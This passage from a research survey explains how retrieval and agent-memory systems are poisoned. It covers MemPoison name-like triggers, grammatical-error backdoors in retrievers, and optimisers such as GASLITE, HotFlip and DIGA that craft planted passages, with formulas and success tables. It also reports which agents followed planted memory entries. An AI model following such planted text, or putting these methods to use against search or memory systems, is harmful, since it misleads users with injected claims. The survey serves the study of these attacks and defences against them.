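That assumption does not hold for many current agents, which use a language model to decide what to remember and to rewrite it before storage. *MemPoison* (Wang, Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on these systems for an attacker who can only talk to the agent or place text where the agent will read it. The trigger is a short phrase that resembles a name, because models tend to copy names unchanged when they rewrite text.

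The trigger's effect on retrieval depends on two quantities that the attacker tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conc}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert E(x_i)-\mu\rVert^2 \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{iso}}=\frac{1}{BN}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\ \delta-\lVert E(x_i)-c_n\rVert\right)$$

The $x_i$ are $B$ varied texts that all contain the trigger, and $\mu$ is the average of their embeddings, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{conc}}$ is small when the embeddings form a tight cluster. The $c_n$ are the centres of $N$ groups of ordinary texts, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{iso}}$ is zero once the triggered texts are at least a distance $\delta$ from every centre. With invented numbers, a question containing the trigger might score 0.9 with the planted entry and 0.4 with the best genuine one. Without the trigger, the same question might score 0.2 with the planted entry and 0.8 with the genuine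 one.

Wang and colleagues tested personal, medical and financial agents, each with 2,000 genuine entries and one planted entry. They compared ordinary RAG storage with three memory systems that select and rewrite what they store. Each range below covers the three agents:

| Storage | AgentPoison: planted entry ranked first | AgentPoison: answer followed it | MemPoison: planted entry ranked first | MemPoison: answer followed it |
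|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 43–83% | 43–72% | 92–100% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 10–54% | 6–31% | 91–94% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 0–2% | 0–2% | 79–90% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–3% | 0–2% | 94–98% | 91–95% |

AgentPoison did badly on the memory systems because they often dropped its trigger, rewrote it, or stored it separately from the false content. Wang and colleagues also adapted it to a setting it was not designed for, so the comparison is a little unfair.

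Both the clustering and separation objectives helped the attack. For the personal agent on Mem0, the planted entry ranked first for 98% of triggered questions with both objectives, 56% without clustering, and 78% without separation. Triggers of three tokens worked best, because a single token was too short to work reliably across different questions and the memory system was more likely to rewrite longer phrases. The attack also tended to work better on embedding models that give random pairs of texts high similarity, the same narrow-cone pattern that Chen and colleagues link to sticky tokens.

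On Hermes, a popular open-source agent, the share of answers that followed the planted entry depended on the language model. It was 100% with three of the seven models, 71% with GPT-5.4, and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6, which usually kept the malicious text out of memory.

All these rates assume that the question contains the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide the phrase in a page the user asks the agent to summarise, or choose a phrase that fits the user's habits, but the rates don't include the chance that this works. An attacker could instead use a product name, since users already type those, but genuine pages contain the name too, so the planted text would no longer be alone in its cluster.

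### Backdoored retrievers

An attacker who can alter a retriever's training data can make it learn to associate texts that share a trigger, without having to find an unusual region in its embeddings. *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used grammatical errors as the trigger, adding them to both the question and the passage that answered it in 20% of DPR's training examples. Since training pulls each question towards its passage, DPR also learned to match texts with errors to each other.

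The researchers then added errors to 10,000 of the 21 million passages in the collection, a poisoning rate they report as 0.048%. The rate is small, but it leaves out the altered training data, and few attackers could get 10,000 passages into someone else's collection. When questions contained errors, at least one of these passages reached the top five for 8.8% to 52.2% of questions, depending on the dataset. For error-free questions, the share was 1.5% or less.

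Training with "hard negatives", a common method, made the backdoor stronger. Hard negatives are passages that resemble the question but don't answer it, and training on them teaches the retriever to keep the two apart. These passages were nearly all free of errors, so they did little to teach DPR to separate one faulty text from another. When Long and colleagues used only hard negatives on a dataset called WebQuestions, top-five success rose from 12.5% to 59.9%. But the planted passages then also appeared for 14.5% of error-free questions, which would make the attack easier to notice.

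Older backdoors used rare words, mostly in models that classify text. Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, explain why rare words are convenient, and the reason differs from why rarity helps in BM25. A model adjusts a token's embedding mainly when the token occurs in its training text. If an attacker changes the embedding of a rare word, normal training seldom changes it back, and the model performs the same on ordinary text. They tested this in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data, and found that less than 1% of the devices were enough to install a backdoor.

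### Are medium-frequency words better triggers?

An attacker may do better with a medium-frequency word than with the rarest one. In *BFClass*, Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, using trigger words of different frequencies. Rare words required fewer altered training examples to reach a 90% success rate, but many text-processing systems replace very rare words with a generic "unknown" token, which would remove the trigger. Rare triggers were also easy to spot in a simple plot, because they occurred in only a few reviews, all with the same label. The most common words required too many altered examples. The researchers concluded that medium-frequency words were the best triggers, since many unaltered reviews also contained them.

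This can't be applied directly to search, because a classifier's backdoor links a word to a label, while a planted passage has to outrank other passages. An ordinary word appears in more genuine pages, so the planted passage would face more competition, and it could also appear for people the attacker wasn't targeting. Long and colleagues provide a little evidence from a retriever, although they compared types of error, not word frequencies. On WebQuestions, wrong prepositions got a planted passage into the top five for only 2.2% of questions, compared with 20.2% for substituted synonyms and 20.4% for wrong verb forms. Prepositions are among the most common words in English, but so are articles, and errors in articles and similar words reached 13.2%, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

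## How is an adversarial string made to match many queries?

A trigger works only if it appears in a user's question. Attackers who can't arrange that can instead optimise a passage to score well for as many as possible of the questions people already ask. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang et al., 2023) introduced this attack on dense retrievers. The attack is white-box, so the attacker needs a copy of the embedding model.

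A passage that ranks high for a large share of varied queries is called a hub, and the attacker tries to create one. Hubs also arise without an attacker, because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and some texts in such spaces end up close to many others. According to *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), a normal document typically appears in the top results for 2–5% of queries, and a hub for 20–50% or more.

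### Aiming at the average question

Suppose the powder company wants its page to appear for every question about the Tervolo kettle, and has collected a sample of such questions. For each one, the page must beat the score of the last genuine passage that makes the list. If the retriever returns ten results, that is the tenth-best score. The company would like to maximise the number of questions for which this happens:

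$$\max_{p}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\left[E(q)\cdot E(p)>\epsilon_q\right]$$

$Q$ is the sample of questions, $|Q|$ is its size, and $q$ is one question in it. $p$ is the planted passage, $E$ turns a text into its embedding, and the dot is the dot product. $\epsilon_q$ is the score $p$ must beat for question $q$. The bold 1 equals one when the bracketed condition is true and zero otherwise.

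This version has two problems. The company can't read the whole collection, so it doesn't know the values of $\epsilon_q$. And the count stays flat until a passage crosses a threshold, so it gives no hint about which small edits are improvements. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, therefore drop the thresholds and maximise the average similarity instead. Because the dot product is linear, the average of the similarities equals the similarity to the average, which gives the objective of their attack, GASLITE:

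$$p_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{p}\ \left(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\right)\cdot E(p)$$

The part in brackets is the average of the questions' embeddings, called their centroid. "Arg max" means the passage $p$ that makes the expression as large as possible, and $p_{\text{adv}}$ is the name for that passage. The thresholds and the collection have disappeared, and however many questions the company has collected, it has only one target to aim at. (On retrievers that use the raw dot product, a passage can also gain by having a longer embedding, not just one that points the right way.)

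An example shows when this works. The embeddings of three questions about the kettle are arrows of length one on a sheet of paper, pointing at 0, 20 and 40 degrees. Each question has one good genuine passage, whose arrow rises off the paper at 25 degrees, directly above the question's arrow. That passage scores cos 25° = 0.906 with its own question and less with the other two. A planted passage whose arrow lies flat on the paper at 20 degrees scores 1 with the middle question and cos 20° = 0.940 with each of the outer ones, so it ranks first for all three.

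If the questions are further apart, at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, a planted passage at 40 degrees scores only cos 40° = 0.766 with the outer two. The genuine passages still score 0.906, so they outrank it for both.

The second case also shows that maximizing average similarity doesn't always produce the best attack. The middle passage has an average similarity of 0.844 and wins one question. A passage at 20 degrees would score 0.940, 0.940 and 0.500, an average of only 0.793, yet it would win two. In tests on questions about a single topic, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the share of questions for which the passage reached the top ten closely tracked its average similarity, so maximizing the average seems to sacrifice little when the questions are similar.

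A second planted passage at 80 degrees would win the remaining question. When both attacks can plant several passages, they sort the sample into groups of similar questions using k-means, a standard clustering method, and make one passage for each group. Finding the best grouping is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared k-means with several alternatives and found that it generally did best, although a greedy method with access to the collection sometimes did slightly better when only a few passages were allowed.

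### Finding text that points the right way

Calculating the average is easy, but finding a text whose embedding points in that direction is hard, because there is no simple way to turn a list of numbers back into words. There are also too many possible texts to try them all. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) gives the example of a 30-token passage from a vocabulary of 32,500, which allows about 10¹³⁵ possibilities.

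Even testing one swap at a time takes a lot of computation. A string of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of about 30,000 allow about three million single swaps, and scoring each one exactly would require a separate run of the embedding model.

Most of these attacks avoid that with a method from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), *HotFlip*. It was designed to fool text classifiers. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" in a news item about Soweto's centenary moved the classifier from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%. The method finds such changes by estimating the effect of every possible swap from a single forward and backward run of the model. For search, the estimate is:

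$$\Delta S\approx\left(e_v-e_{t}\right)\cdot\nabla_{e_{t}}S$$

Here $S$ is the passage's similarity to the target, and $\Delta S$ is the change in that similarity. The token now in the passage is $t$, and the proposed replacement is $v$. The model initially represents these tokens as lists of numbers, $e_t$ and $e_v$. The gradient $\nabla_{e_t}S$ gives the slope of $S$ with respect to each number in $e_t$.

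In an invented two-dimensional example, the current token is at (0.1, 0.4) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). Replacing the token with one at (0.5, 0.3) changes it by (0.4, −0.1), for an estimated gain of 0.4 × 0.5 + (−0.1) × (−0.2) = 0.22. A different replacement at (0.2, −0.2) has an estimated gain of 0.17. The first looks better, but the gradient is only reliable for small changes, and swapping a whole token is a large one. When the attacker runs the model on both versions, the first might gain 0.04 and the second 0.11.

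The attacker therefore uses the estimate to draw up a shortlist, scores the shortlisted swaps exactly, keeps the best one if it helps, and repeats. Su and colleagues found that the estimate ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time, but ranked it in the top ten 58% of the time. With tens of thousands of candidates, that makes the estimate quite good for drawing up a shortlist but bad for choosing the final swap.

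### Why the string must survive being read back

The optimiser works on tokens, but an attacker can only publish text. When the search system indexes the page, its tokenizer splits the text again, possibly into different tokens. Suppose the optimiser finds that the tokens "ter" and "volo" work well side by side. On the page they become "tervolo", which the tokenizer might split into "terv" and "olo". These tokens produce a different embedding, so the optimised score is lost.

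Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this mismatch was a major reason strings made with Zhong and colleagues' method did badly once published as text. On three of the nine retrievers they tested, those strings were less successful than copying the question into the passage. GASLITE converts every candidate to text and back during the search and throws out any that change.

The result usually looks like gibberish because the objective rewards similarity to the target, not grammar or sense. If a fragment of a surname or half a word in another language raises the score slightly, the search keeps it. The 2026 robustness study by Li and colleagues, who ran a HotFlip attack on a retriever built from a large language model, describes strings that often mix scripts and languages. Words from the topic also appear, but in no sensible order. This makes the strings easy for readers and perplexity filters to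 notice. Attackers can add a reward for fluency, but this makes the attack somewhat less successful.

Another method changes a document's embeddings first and then recovers the words. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025) start from a genuine document and train one model to reconstruct text from the embeddings of its tokens. A second, much smaller model alters those embeddings to change the words as much as possible while keeping the embedding of the whole document almost the same. The new document ranks about where the original did, so the attacker needs no sample of questions. The method takes under two minutes per document, about a quarter of the time of the fastest HotFlip-based method, and produces text with lower perplexity. The text is still meant to be nonsense to a human reader, so it would be more useful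 for filling search results with junk than for spreading a particular claim.

### From Zhong and colleagues to GASLITE

Zhong and colleagues started with a random passage from the collection and replaced its tokens one at a time, for 5,000 steps. They tested the resulting passages on questions the attack hadn't seen, and counted a success whenever at least one planted passage reached the top 20. On Natural Questions, a collection of about 2.6 million Wikipedia passages, the results depended heavily on the retriever:

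| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 planted passages | 50 planted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever-MS | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR (trained on Natural Questions) | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 passages, all the retrievers failed on at least half of the questions. The passages made for Contriever also worked on collections they were not designed for. Fifty of them reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions in a collection of financial documents. The researchers found that overlap between the training and test questions did not fully explain this.

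Most of these passages carried no message. When Zhong and colleagues fixed a conspiracy claim at the start and optimised only the rest, the success rate on Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage, and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. The fixed words shift the embedding towards their own subject, so the optimised text has to offset that shift.

The same approach failed against BM25. For each group of questions, the passage with the highest average keyword score was one common word, such as "what", repeated 50 times. None of these passages reached the top 20 for any question. A rare word would help with only a few of the questions, and BM25 gives common words little weight.

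The original attack was also slow because each step compared the passage with the sample questions one by one. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) averages the questions' embeddings first and compares the passage with that single average. This keeps the target mathematically the same and cuts the time per passage from about four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware.

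Su and colleagues improved the search for token swaps. HotFlip picks one position in the passage at random and shortlists swaps only there, so it can waste time on positions where no swap helps. Their version shortlists the most promising swaps across all positions. A single planted passage made this way ranked in the top 20 on ANCE for 80.9% of Natural Questions queries, about 15 percentage points more than with HotFlip.

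That implies a success rate of about 66% for HotFlip on a retriever where Zhong and colleagues had reported 1%. Some attack settings differed, but the most obvious difference is that Su and colleagues searched a random sample of 10,000 passages instead of the full 2.6 million. A smaller collection has fewer passages that match a query well, so a planted passage can rank highly with a lower score. Success rates from collections of different sizes can't be compared directly, and a rate measured on a few thousand documents is weak evidence of how well an attack would work on the web.

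GASLITE uses the average as its target and improves the search in three ways. It changes tokens in several positions in each round, averages the gradient over slightly altered versions of the string to make its estimates more reliable, and includes the check that the string survives being turned into text and back. Ben-Tov and Sharif removed these one at a time in a one-passage attack on Harry Potter questions, using the retriever E5. The full method reached the top ten for 84.6% of the questions it had been optimised on. This fell to 80.7% without multiple changes per round, 74.4% without the text check, and 71.2% without gradient averaging. Returning to the slower question-by-question objective, also without gradient averaging, reduced it to 7.2%. They caution that their code favours the averaged target, and since the two objectives have the same solution, the last figure mostly reflects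 the difference in speed.

Every GASLITE passage begins with a readable statement the attacker wants to spread, followed by a string of about 100 tokens. The attack would work slightly better if the string came first, but then a reader would see the gibberish before the message. Making one passage takes roughly an hour on a single consumer graphics card.

### How much must the attacker know about the questions?

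Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine retrievers on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real search queries. The attacker knew either the exact question, its topic, or only a broad sample of what people ask. The table shows the share of questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top ten. Its first column covers query stuffing, where the attacker copies the known question into the passage after their own statement, with no optimisation.

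| Retriever | Exact question, stuffing | Exact question, GASLITE | Topic, GASLITE (10 passages) | Any question, GASLITE (100 passages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 96.1% | 100% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | 58.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | 90.2% | 100% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | 58.8% | 100% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | 30.6% | 100% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | 45.1% | 100% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
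| GTR-T5 | 56.9% | 100% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | 33.3% | 100% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | 33.3% | 100% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

#### One known question

For the first test, the researchers chose 50 questions at random and planted one passage for each. Each passage opened with a toxic statement unrelated to the question, which never reached the top ten on its own. With a GASLITE string attached, the passage ranked first for every question on all nine retrievers. Stuffing put it first for 6% to 84% of questions.

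Stuffing looked more effective in the experiments by Sung and colleagues, but their collections held only a few thousand documents, and MS MARCO is over a thousand times larger. The unrelated statement before the copied question may also have made stuffing less effective on MS MARCO.

Optimisation isn't always necessary either. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the test on Qwen3-Embedding, a newer retriever built from a language model. Stuffing ranked first for 98% of questions and GASLITE for 96%. An attacker who knows the exact question has no reason to use gibberish against a retriever like that.

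#### A known topic

Ben-Tov and Sharif consider this level the most realistic. They chose eight topics, including vaccines, mortgages, iPhones and Boston, each with 116 to 494 queries in MS MARCO. They used half of each topic's queries for the attack and measured its success on the other half. Each planted passage began with a negative claim about the topic.

Ten passages, about one in every 880,000, reached the top ten for most of the unseen questions on six of the nine retrievers. Stuffing almost stopped working at this level, averaging about 1%, while Zhong and colleagues' method averaged 16%. Stuffing probably did poorly partly because a passage has room for only a few copied questions, and the embedding of a list of questions isn't necessarily close to the average of their embeddings.

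The researchers also tested a more readable alternative on E5, for two of the topics. They had a language model summarise the best genuine result for each question in a group, then attached that summary to the attacker's claim. The combined passage reached the top ten for 18% of the Harry Potter questions and 2% of the mortgage questions, compared with 81% and 72% for GASLITE. Clear, relevant writing therefore helps a little, but it competes with thousands of genuine passages that are also clear and relevant.

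Near-copies of the questions used in the attack account for some of its success on unseen questions, but not most of it. Ben-Tov and Sharif checked this on two topics by keeping only the 30% of test questions that least resembled any question the attacker had. Success fell from 64% to 57% for iPhones and from 72% to 59% for mortgages. The attacker may not need real queries. When the researchers asked a language model to invent about 250 questions per topic and optimised the attack for those, it sometimes did about as well, though the result depended heavily on how good the invented questions were.

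#### Any question at all

At the third level, the attacker has a sample of 25,000 varied queries and tries to appear for every query. Ben-Tov and Sharif summarise the result as 5–20% for most models with 100 passages. That is a little generous, since only four of the nine retrievers fall in that range, while two are far above it and three are below. A single passage achieved nothing on most retrievers. Stuffing also failed on most, though it reached 8% on Arctic.

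The attack is limited both by the distance between questions and by the difficulty of finding text with the right embedding. To separate the two, the researchers also calculated what would happen if an attacker could plant the average embeddings directly, without having to write text that produces them. With 100 of these ideal passages, MiniLM would still return one in its top ten for only 1.3% of questions, compared with 0.9% for GASLITE's real text. A better search for words would therefore barely help on MiniLM, and the attacker would need many more passages. On Arctic the ideal passages would succeed for 81% of questions and on E5 for 47%, compared with 19% and 10% for GASLITE. For those two retrievers, the main difficulty is finding text whose embedding points in the right direction, so a better optimiser could make the attack considerably stronger without more passages.

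## Which retrievers are vulnerable, and does the attack survive a full search pipeline?

GASLITE's success varied widely between retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif found two properties that are likely linked to a retriever's vulnerability, how it scores similarity and how its embeddings spread out, but left open whether either causes it.

### Dot products reward long embeddings

Some retrievers score passages by cosine, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings. Others use the raw dot product, which also depends on their lengths:

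$$E(q)\cdot E(p)=\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(p)\rVert\cos\theta$$

The double bars stand for length, and $\theta$ is the angle between the question and the passage. The passage's length affects the ranking, but the question's length doesn't, because it is the same for every passage.

In the earlier example of three questions at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, a planted passage at 40 degrees scored 0.766 with the outer two and lost to genuine passages that scored 0.906. If its embedding were twice as long, it would score 1.53 with them and win all three questions. A longer embedding helps only if it already points roughly toward the question. At 80 degrees from a question, the planted embedding would need to be more than five times as long to win. Beyond 90 degrees the score is negative, so extra length would lower it further.

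GASLITE finds text with long embeddings. One test question asked for the name of the horse ridden by the fictional cowboy Hopalong Cassidy. On Contriever-MS, which uses the dot product, the planted passage scored 4.29 and the best genuine one 1.97. Even a word-for-word copy of the question would have scored only 2.36. On E5, which uses cosine, no passage can score above 1, and the planted passage outscored the best genuine one, 0.98 to 0.91.

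Dot-product retrievers were more vulnerable on average, but mostly because of Contriever. In the single-topic test, the four dot-product retrievers averaged 79% and the five cosine retrievers 52%. Without the two versions of Contriever, the dot-product average drops to 58%, and two cosine retrievers, Arctic and E5, were more vulnerable than either remaining dot-product retriever. For ANCE, one of the remaining dot-product retrievers, an optimiser seems unable to lengthen an embedding by much. In the single-question test, adding a GASLITE string to an unrelated statement raised its score by only 3% on ANCE, but more than sevenfold on Contriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif don't know what causes the difference.

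mMPNet and aMPNet offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison of dot product and cosine similarity, because they start from the same pretrained model. GASLITE succeeded on 56% of questions with mMPNet, which uses the dot product, and on 27% with aMPNet, which uses cosine. Differences in their later training may account for some of that gap.

### Do crowded embedding spaces help the attacker?

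In some models, the embeddings of all texts point in similar directions. This is called anisotropy, and it is the narrow-cone pattern that came up with sticky tokens. It could help an attacker because a passage in the middle of a narrow cone is close to many questions at once. If a large set of questions has an average pairwise cosine of $\rho$, a passage pointing at their centroid has an average cosine of $\sqrt{\rho}$ with them, which is 0.84 for $\rho$ = 0.7 and 0.22 for $\rho$ = 0.05. But genuine passages also score higher in a narrow cone, so 0.84 may not be enough to outrank them.

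Ben-Tov and Sharif saw the expected pattern when they compared E5 with MiniLM. A toxic statement unrelated to the question had an average similarity of 0.69 on E5 and 0.02 on MiniLM, and GASLITE's success on single topics was 70% and 38%. Arctic fits less well. The same kind of statement scored only 0.17 there, yet the attack succeeded on 79% of questions. (This is a rough measure, since it compares questions with toxic statements and not random texts with each other.)

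In a 2026 robustness study, Li and colleagues tested the idea on seven retrievers, leaving out Contriever because its long embeddings would have distorted the result. For each of three collections, they measured the average similarity of 100,000 random pairs of documents and compared it with the success of a poisoning attack. The correlation was 0.91 on MS MARCO, the only collection where they report a significant one. That figure rests on small differences, because with 50 planted documents the seven success rates on MS MARCO ranged only from 0% to 10%.

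A correlation across seven models can't show cause either. Li and colleagues retrained a small Qwen3 model to spread out its embeddings, which cut their average similarity in one collection from 0.80 to 0.14 without hurting search quality. The retrained model was not consistently more robust to misspelled and reworded questions, and they did not test it on planted text. Anisotropy may be a useful warning sign, but these results don't confirm that it makes a retriever easier to poison.

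### Eight retrievers under the same attack

In the study's main poisoning test, Li and colleagues used HotFlip with full access to each model. They optimised 50-token documents on training questions, planted 10 or 50 of them in collections of millions of documents, and counted how often at least one reached the top 20 for new questions. Contriever here is the version called Contriever-MS above.

| Retriever | Natural Questions, 10 planted | Natural Questions, 50 planted | MS MARCO, 50 planted | HotpotQA, 50 planted |
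|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78.8% | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 6.3% | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| DIVER | 10.6% | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 5.4% | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Linq | 4.5% | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 0.8% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE (7B) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Much of the early research on corpus poisoning used Contriever, a clear outlier. Anyone who treats its results as typical will greatly overestimate the danger to the other seven retrievers.

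All the retrievers except Contriever and BGE-M3 are adapted large language models. These adapted models were usually harder to attack, but Linq did badly on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Training for questions that need reasoning didn't reliably help. Of the three retrievers trained this way, ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed, only ReasonIR resisted the attack well. Larger models may be slightly harder to attack. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% for the one with 8 billion, although on Natural Questions the 4-billion model resisted slightly better than the largest.

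Nobody outside GTE's developer can say why it did so well, because its training details aren't public. GTE resists planted text while still searching well. Its ranking quality on Natural Questions was 66.8 out of 100, compared with 49.8 for Contriever. Li and colleagues suspected that its robustness came from its attention, which lets each token's representation draw on the tokens after it as well as those before. But giving a small Qwen3 model the same design didn't make it more robust.

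### Why 0% is not a guarantee

Ben-Tov and Sharif's results for newer models look very different, even though some of the names are the same. Both teams planted ten passages in MS MARCO:

| | Li and colleagues | Ben-Tov and Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 retriever | 0.0% (8B version) | 43% (0.6B version) |
| GTE retriever | 0.0% (based on Qwen2 7B) | 53% (based on ModernBERT) |
| Target questions | Any question | Questions on one topic |
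| Optimiser | HotFlip | GASLITE |
| Optimised text | 50 tokens | 100 tokens after a fixed statement |
| Counted as success | Top 20 | Top 10 |

The two GTE models come from the same developer but are built on different language models, so the result for one is weak evidence about the other. The two Qwen3 models are more closely related.

The choice of questions probably explains most of the gap. On E5, ten GASLITE passages aimed at one topic succeeded about seven times as often as a hundred aimed at all questions. The optimiser also matters, since GASLITE's average success rate on single topics was nearly four times that of the older HotFlip-based attack. Model size changed the Qwen3 results on HotpotQA by a factor of about two. These ratios come from separate tests and can't safely be multiplied together, but they suffice to explain how the two sets of results can both be right.

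Li and colleagues call their white-box test an upper bound on the attack's effectiveness. The test gives the attacker full access to the model, but better optimisers exist, so a more skilled attacker could do better. In *TROPT*, which presents a toolkit for optimising text, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 optimisers on four embedding models, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, with the same compute limit for every optimiser on a given model. PAL, MAC and GCG, which were developed to make chatbots break their safety rules, performed best. They beat GASLITE, which was designed to attack retrievers, though all the optimisers kept settings chosen for the chatbot task, which may have put GASLITE at a disadvantage. The optimisers ranked almost the same on the chatbot and retrieval tasks (a correlation of 0.94), so advances in attacks on chatbots are likely to carry over to attacks on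 search.

The 0% result on GTE therefore means that one search method didn't find a string that worked for such varied questions, but such a string may still exist. Repeating the earlier calculation with ideal passages on GTE would show whether the questions are too spread out or suitable words are just hard to find.

The 0% also covers only optimised strings aimed at everyone. It says nothing about a kettle page that simply repeats a customer's question.

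### Attackers who cannot see inside the model

Strings optimised on a public model mostly fail against a hidden one, although this is the simplest attack for someone without access to the target. Li and colleagues planted 50 documents made for each of the eight retrievers in the collections searched by the other seven. The success rate stayed below 1% for every pair on all three datasets, even when the target was Contriever.

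GASLITE's strings also transferred poorly, except between closely related models such as Contriever and Contriever-MS, mMPNet and aMPNet, or E5 and Arctic, which was trained on top of E5. A company that secretly adapts a popular public retriever might therefore still be vulnerable to strings made for the original. Neither team tried to make its strings transferable. Li and colleagues also didn't test the stronger approach of training a copy of the hidden model and attacking the copy, because making good copies of large retrievers takes a lot of computation. They describe this approach as an important open threat.

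An attacker can avoid the transfer problem by querying the target directly. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with DIGA, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines and mutates candidate passages and keeps the highest-scoring ones. DIGA needs scores but no gradients.

DIGA relies on two properties of retrievers. Word order has little effect on a text's embedding, and a few influential tokens determine much of it. If order didn't matter at all, the roughly 10³² arrangements of 30 different words would count as one candidate. There would still be far too many combinations of words to try, so the algorithm also concentrates on the influential tokens. Wang and colleagues report success rates at least as high as those of earlier methods, with much less time and memory.

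The query tests by Li and colleagues give some independent support for both habits. Swapping two words in a question lowered Contriever's ranking quality on Natural Questions by only about 3%. On MS MARCO, replacing one meaningful word with a synonym lowered quality by 22–27% across the retrievers, while deleting all common words such as "the" lowered it by 3–10%. Several retrievers based on language models were more sensitive to word order than Contriever, so this part of DIGA's advantage may be smaller on them.

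Commercial embedding models can also be attacked. In the TROPT paper, Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose weights are secret but which anyone can pay to use. They used random search, which changes part of the string at random, gets the new embedding from the model, and keeps changes that bring it closer to the target. They optimised ten passages on 61 questions about Harry Potter and planted them among more than 8 million others. At least one planted passage reached the top ten for 72–76% of 62 new questions. That range covers both the OpenAI model and E5, which they attacked with full access, so lacking access to the weights made little difference.

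This result covers one proprietary model and one topic, Harry Potter, which was the most vulnerable of the eight topics on each of the three newer models tested earlier. On the small Qwen3 model, GASLITE succeeded on 74% of Harry Potter questions but only 26% of iPhone questions. The attacker must also know which embedding model the search system uses and be able to get embeddings from it. Someone who sees only a chatbot's finished answer has much less information.

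### What chunking and reranking do to planted text

Most of these experiments test only the retriever and leave out chunking and reranking. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks with and without these two steps.

They counted an attack as successful when the language model gave the attacker's chosen answer. PoisonedRAG works by putting the target question into the planted document. Joint-GCG optimises the text against the retriever and the language model together, and RAG Paradox is another attack from earlier research. The researchers designed the last attack in the table, CRCP, for the full pipeline. These are the results for Natural Questions with GPT-4o writing the answers:

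| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| CRCP | 92.8% | 92.2% |

The pattern was the same with five other language models and on two other datasets. The three older attacks succeeded 84–96% of the time without the extra steps and 12–37% with them. (The first range is a little less alarming than it sounds. With PoisonedRAG and GPT-4o, 33% of the answers in the retriever-only test also contained the correct answer, so at least a fifth must have contained both.)

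Chunking can hurt an attack by cutting the planted text in the wrong place. Nie and colleagues measure the damage with a signal retention rate:

$$\text{SRR}=\frac{\max_{c}\ \text{sim}(q,c)}{\text{sim}(q,D)}$$

$D$ is the whole planted document, and $c$ is one of its chunks. If the powder company's page scored 0.9 as a whole and its best chunk scored 0.3, the rate would be 0.33. In a sample of 100 documents cut into chunks of 128 characters, the median rate was between 0.30 and 0.34 for the three older attacks and 0.81 for CRCP. The researchers estimate that a chunk needs a rate of about 0.70 to survive reranking reliably.

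These figures warrant caution. A 128-character chunk is only about 20 words, and even the study's longest chunks, at 512 characters, are several times shorter than OpenAI's default chunk size of 800 tokens. Longer chunks would split planted text less often. The low rate for PoisonedRAG is also surprising, because a document that contains the question should produce at least one chunk that closely matches it.

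Reranking could be a bigger obstacle for gibberish than chunking. A reranker scores passages by how well they answer the question, and a string chosen only for its embedding is unlikely to answer it. But the main comparison added chunking and reranking together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

CRCP shows that the protection is weak against an attacker who plans for it. This attack uses chunks meant to make sense on their own and score well with both a retriever and a reranker. When Nie and colleagues optimised for retrieval alone, success fell to 14%, about the same as PoisonedRAG. Success was 43% without the part that rewards coherent chunks and 56% without the part that targets the reranker. The main version of the attack relies on the attacker having a reranker of the same type as the target's to practise on.

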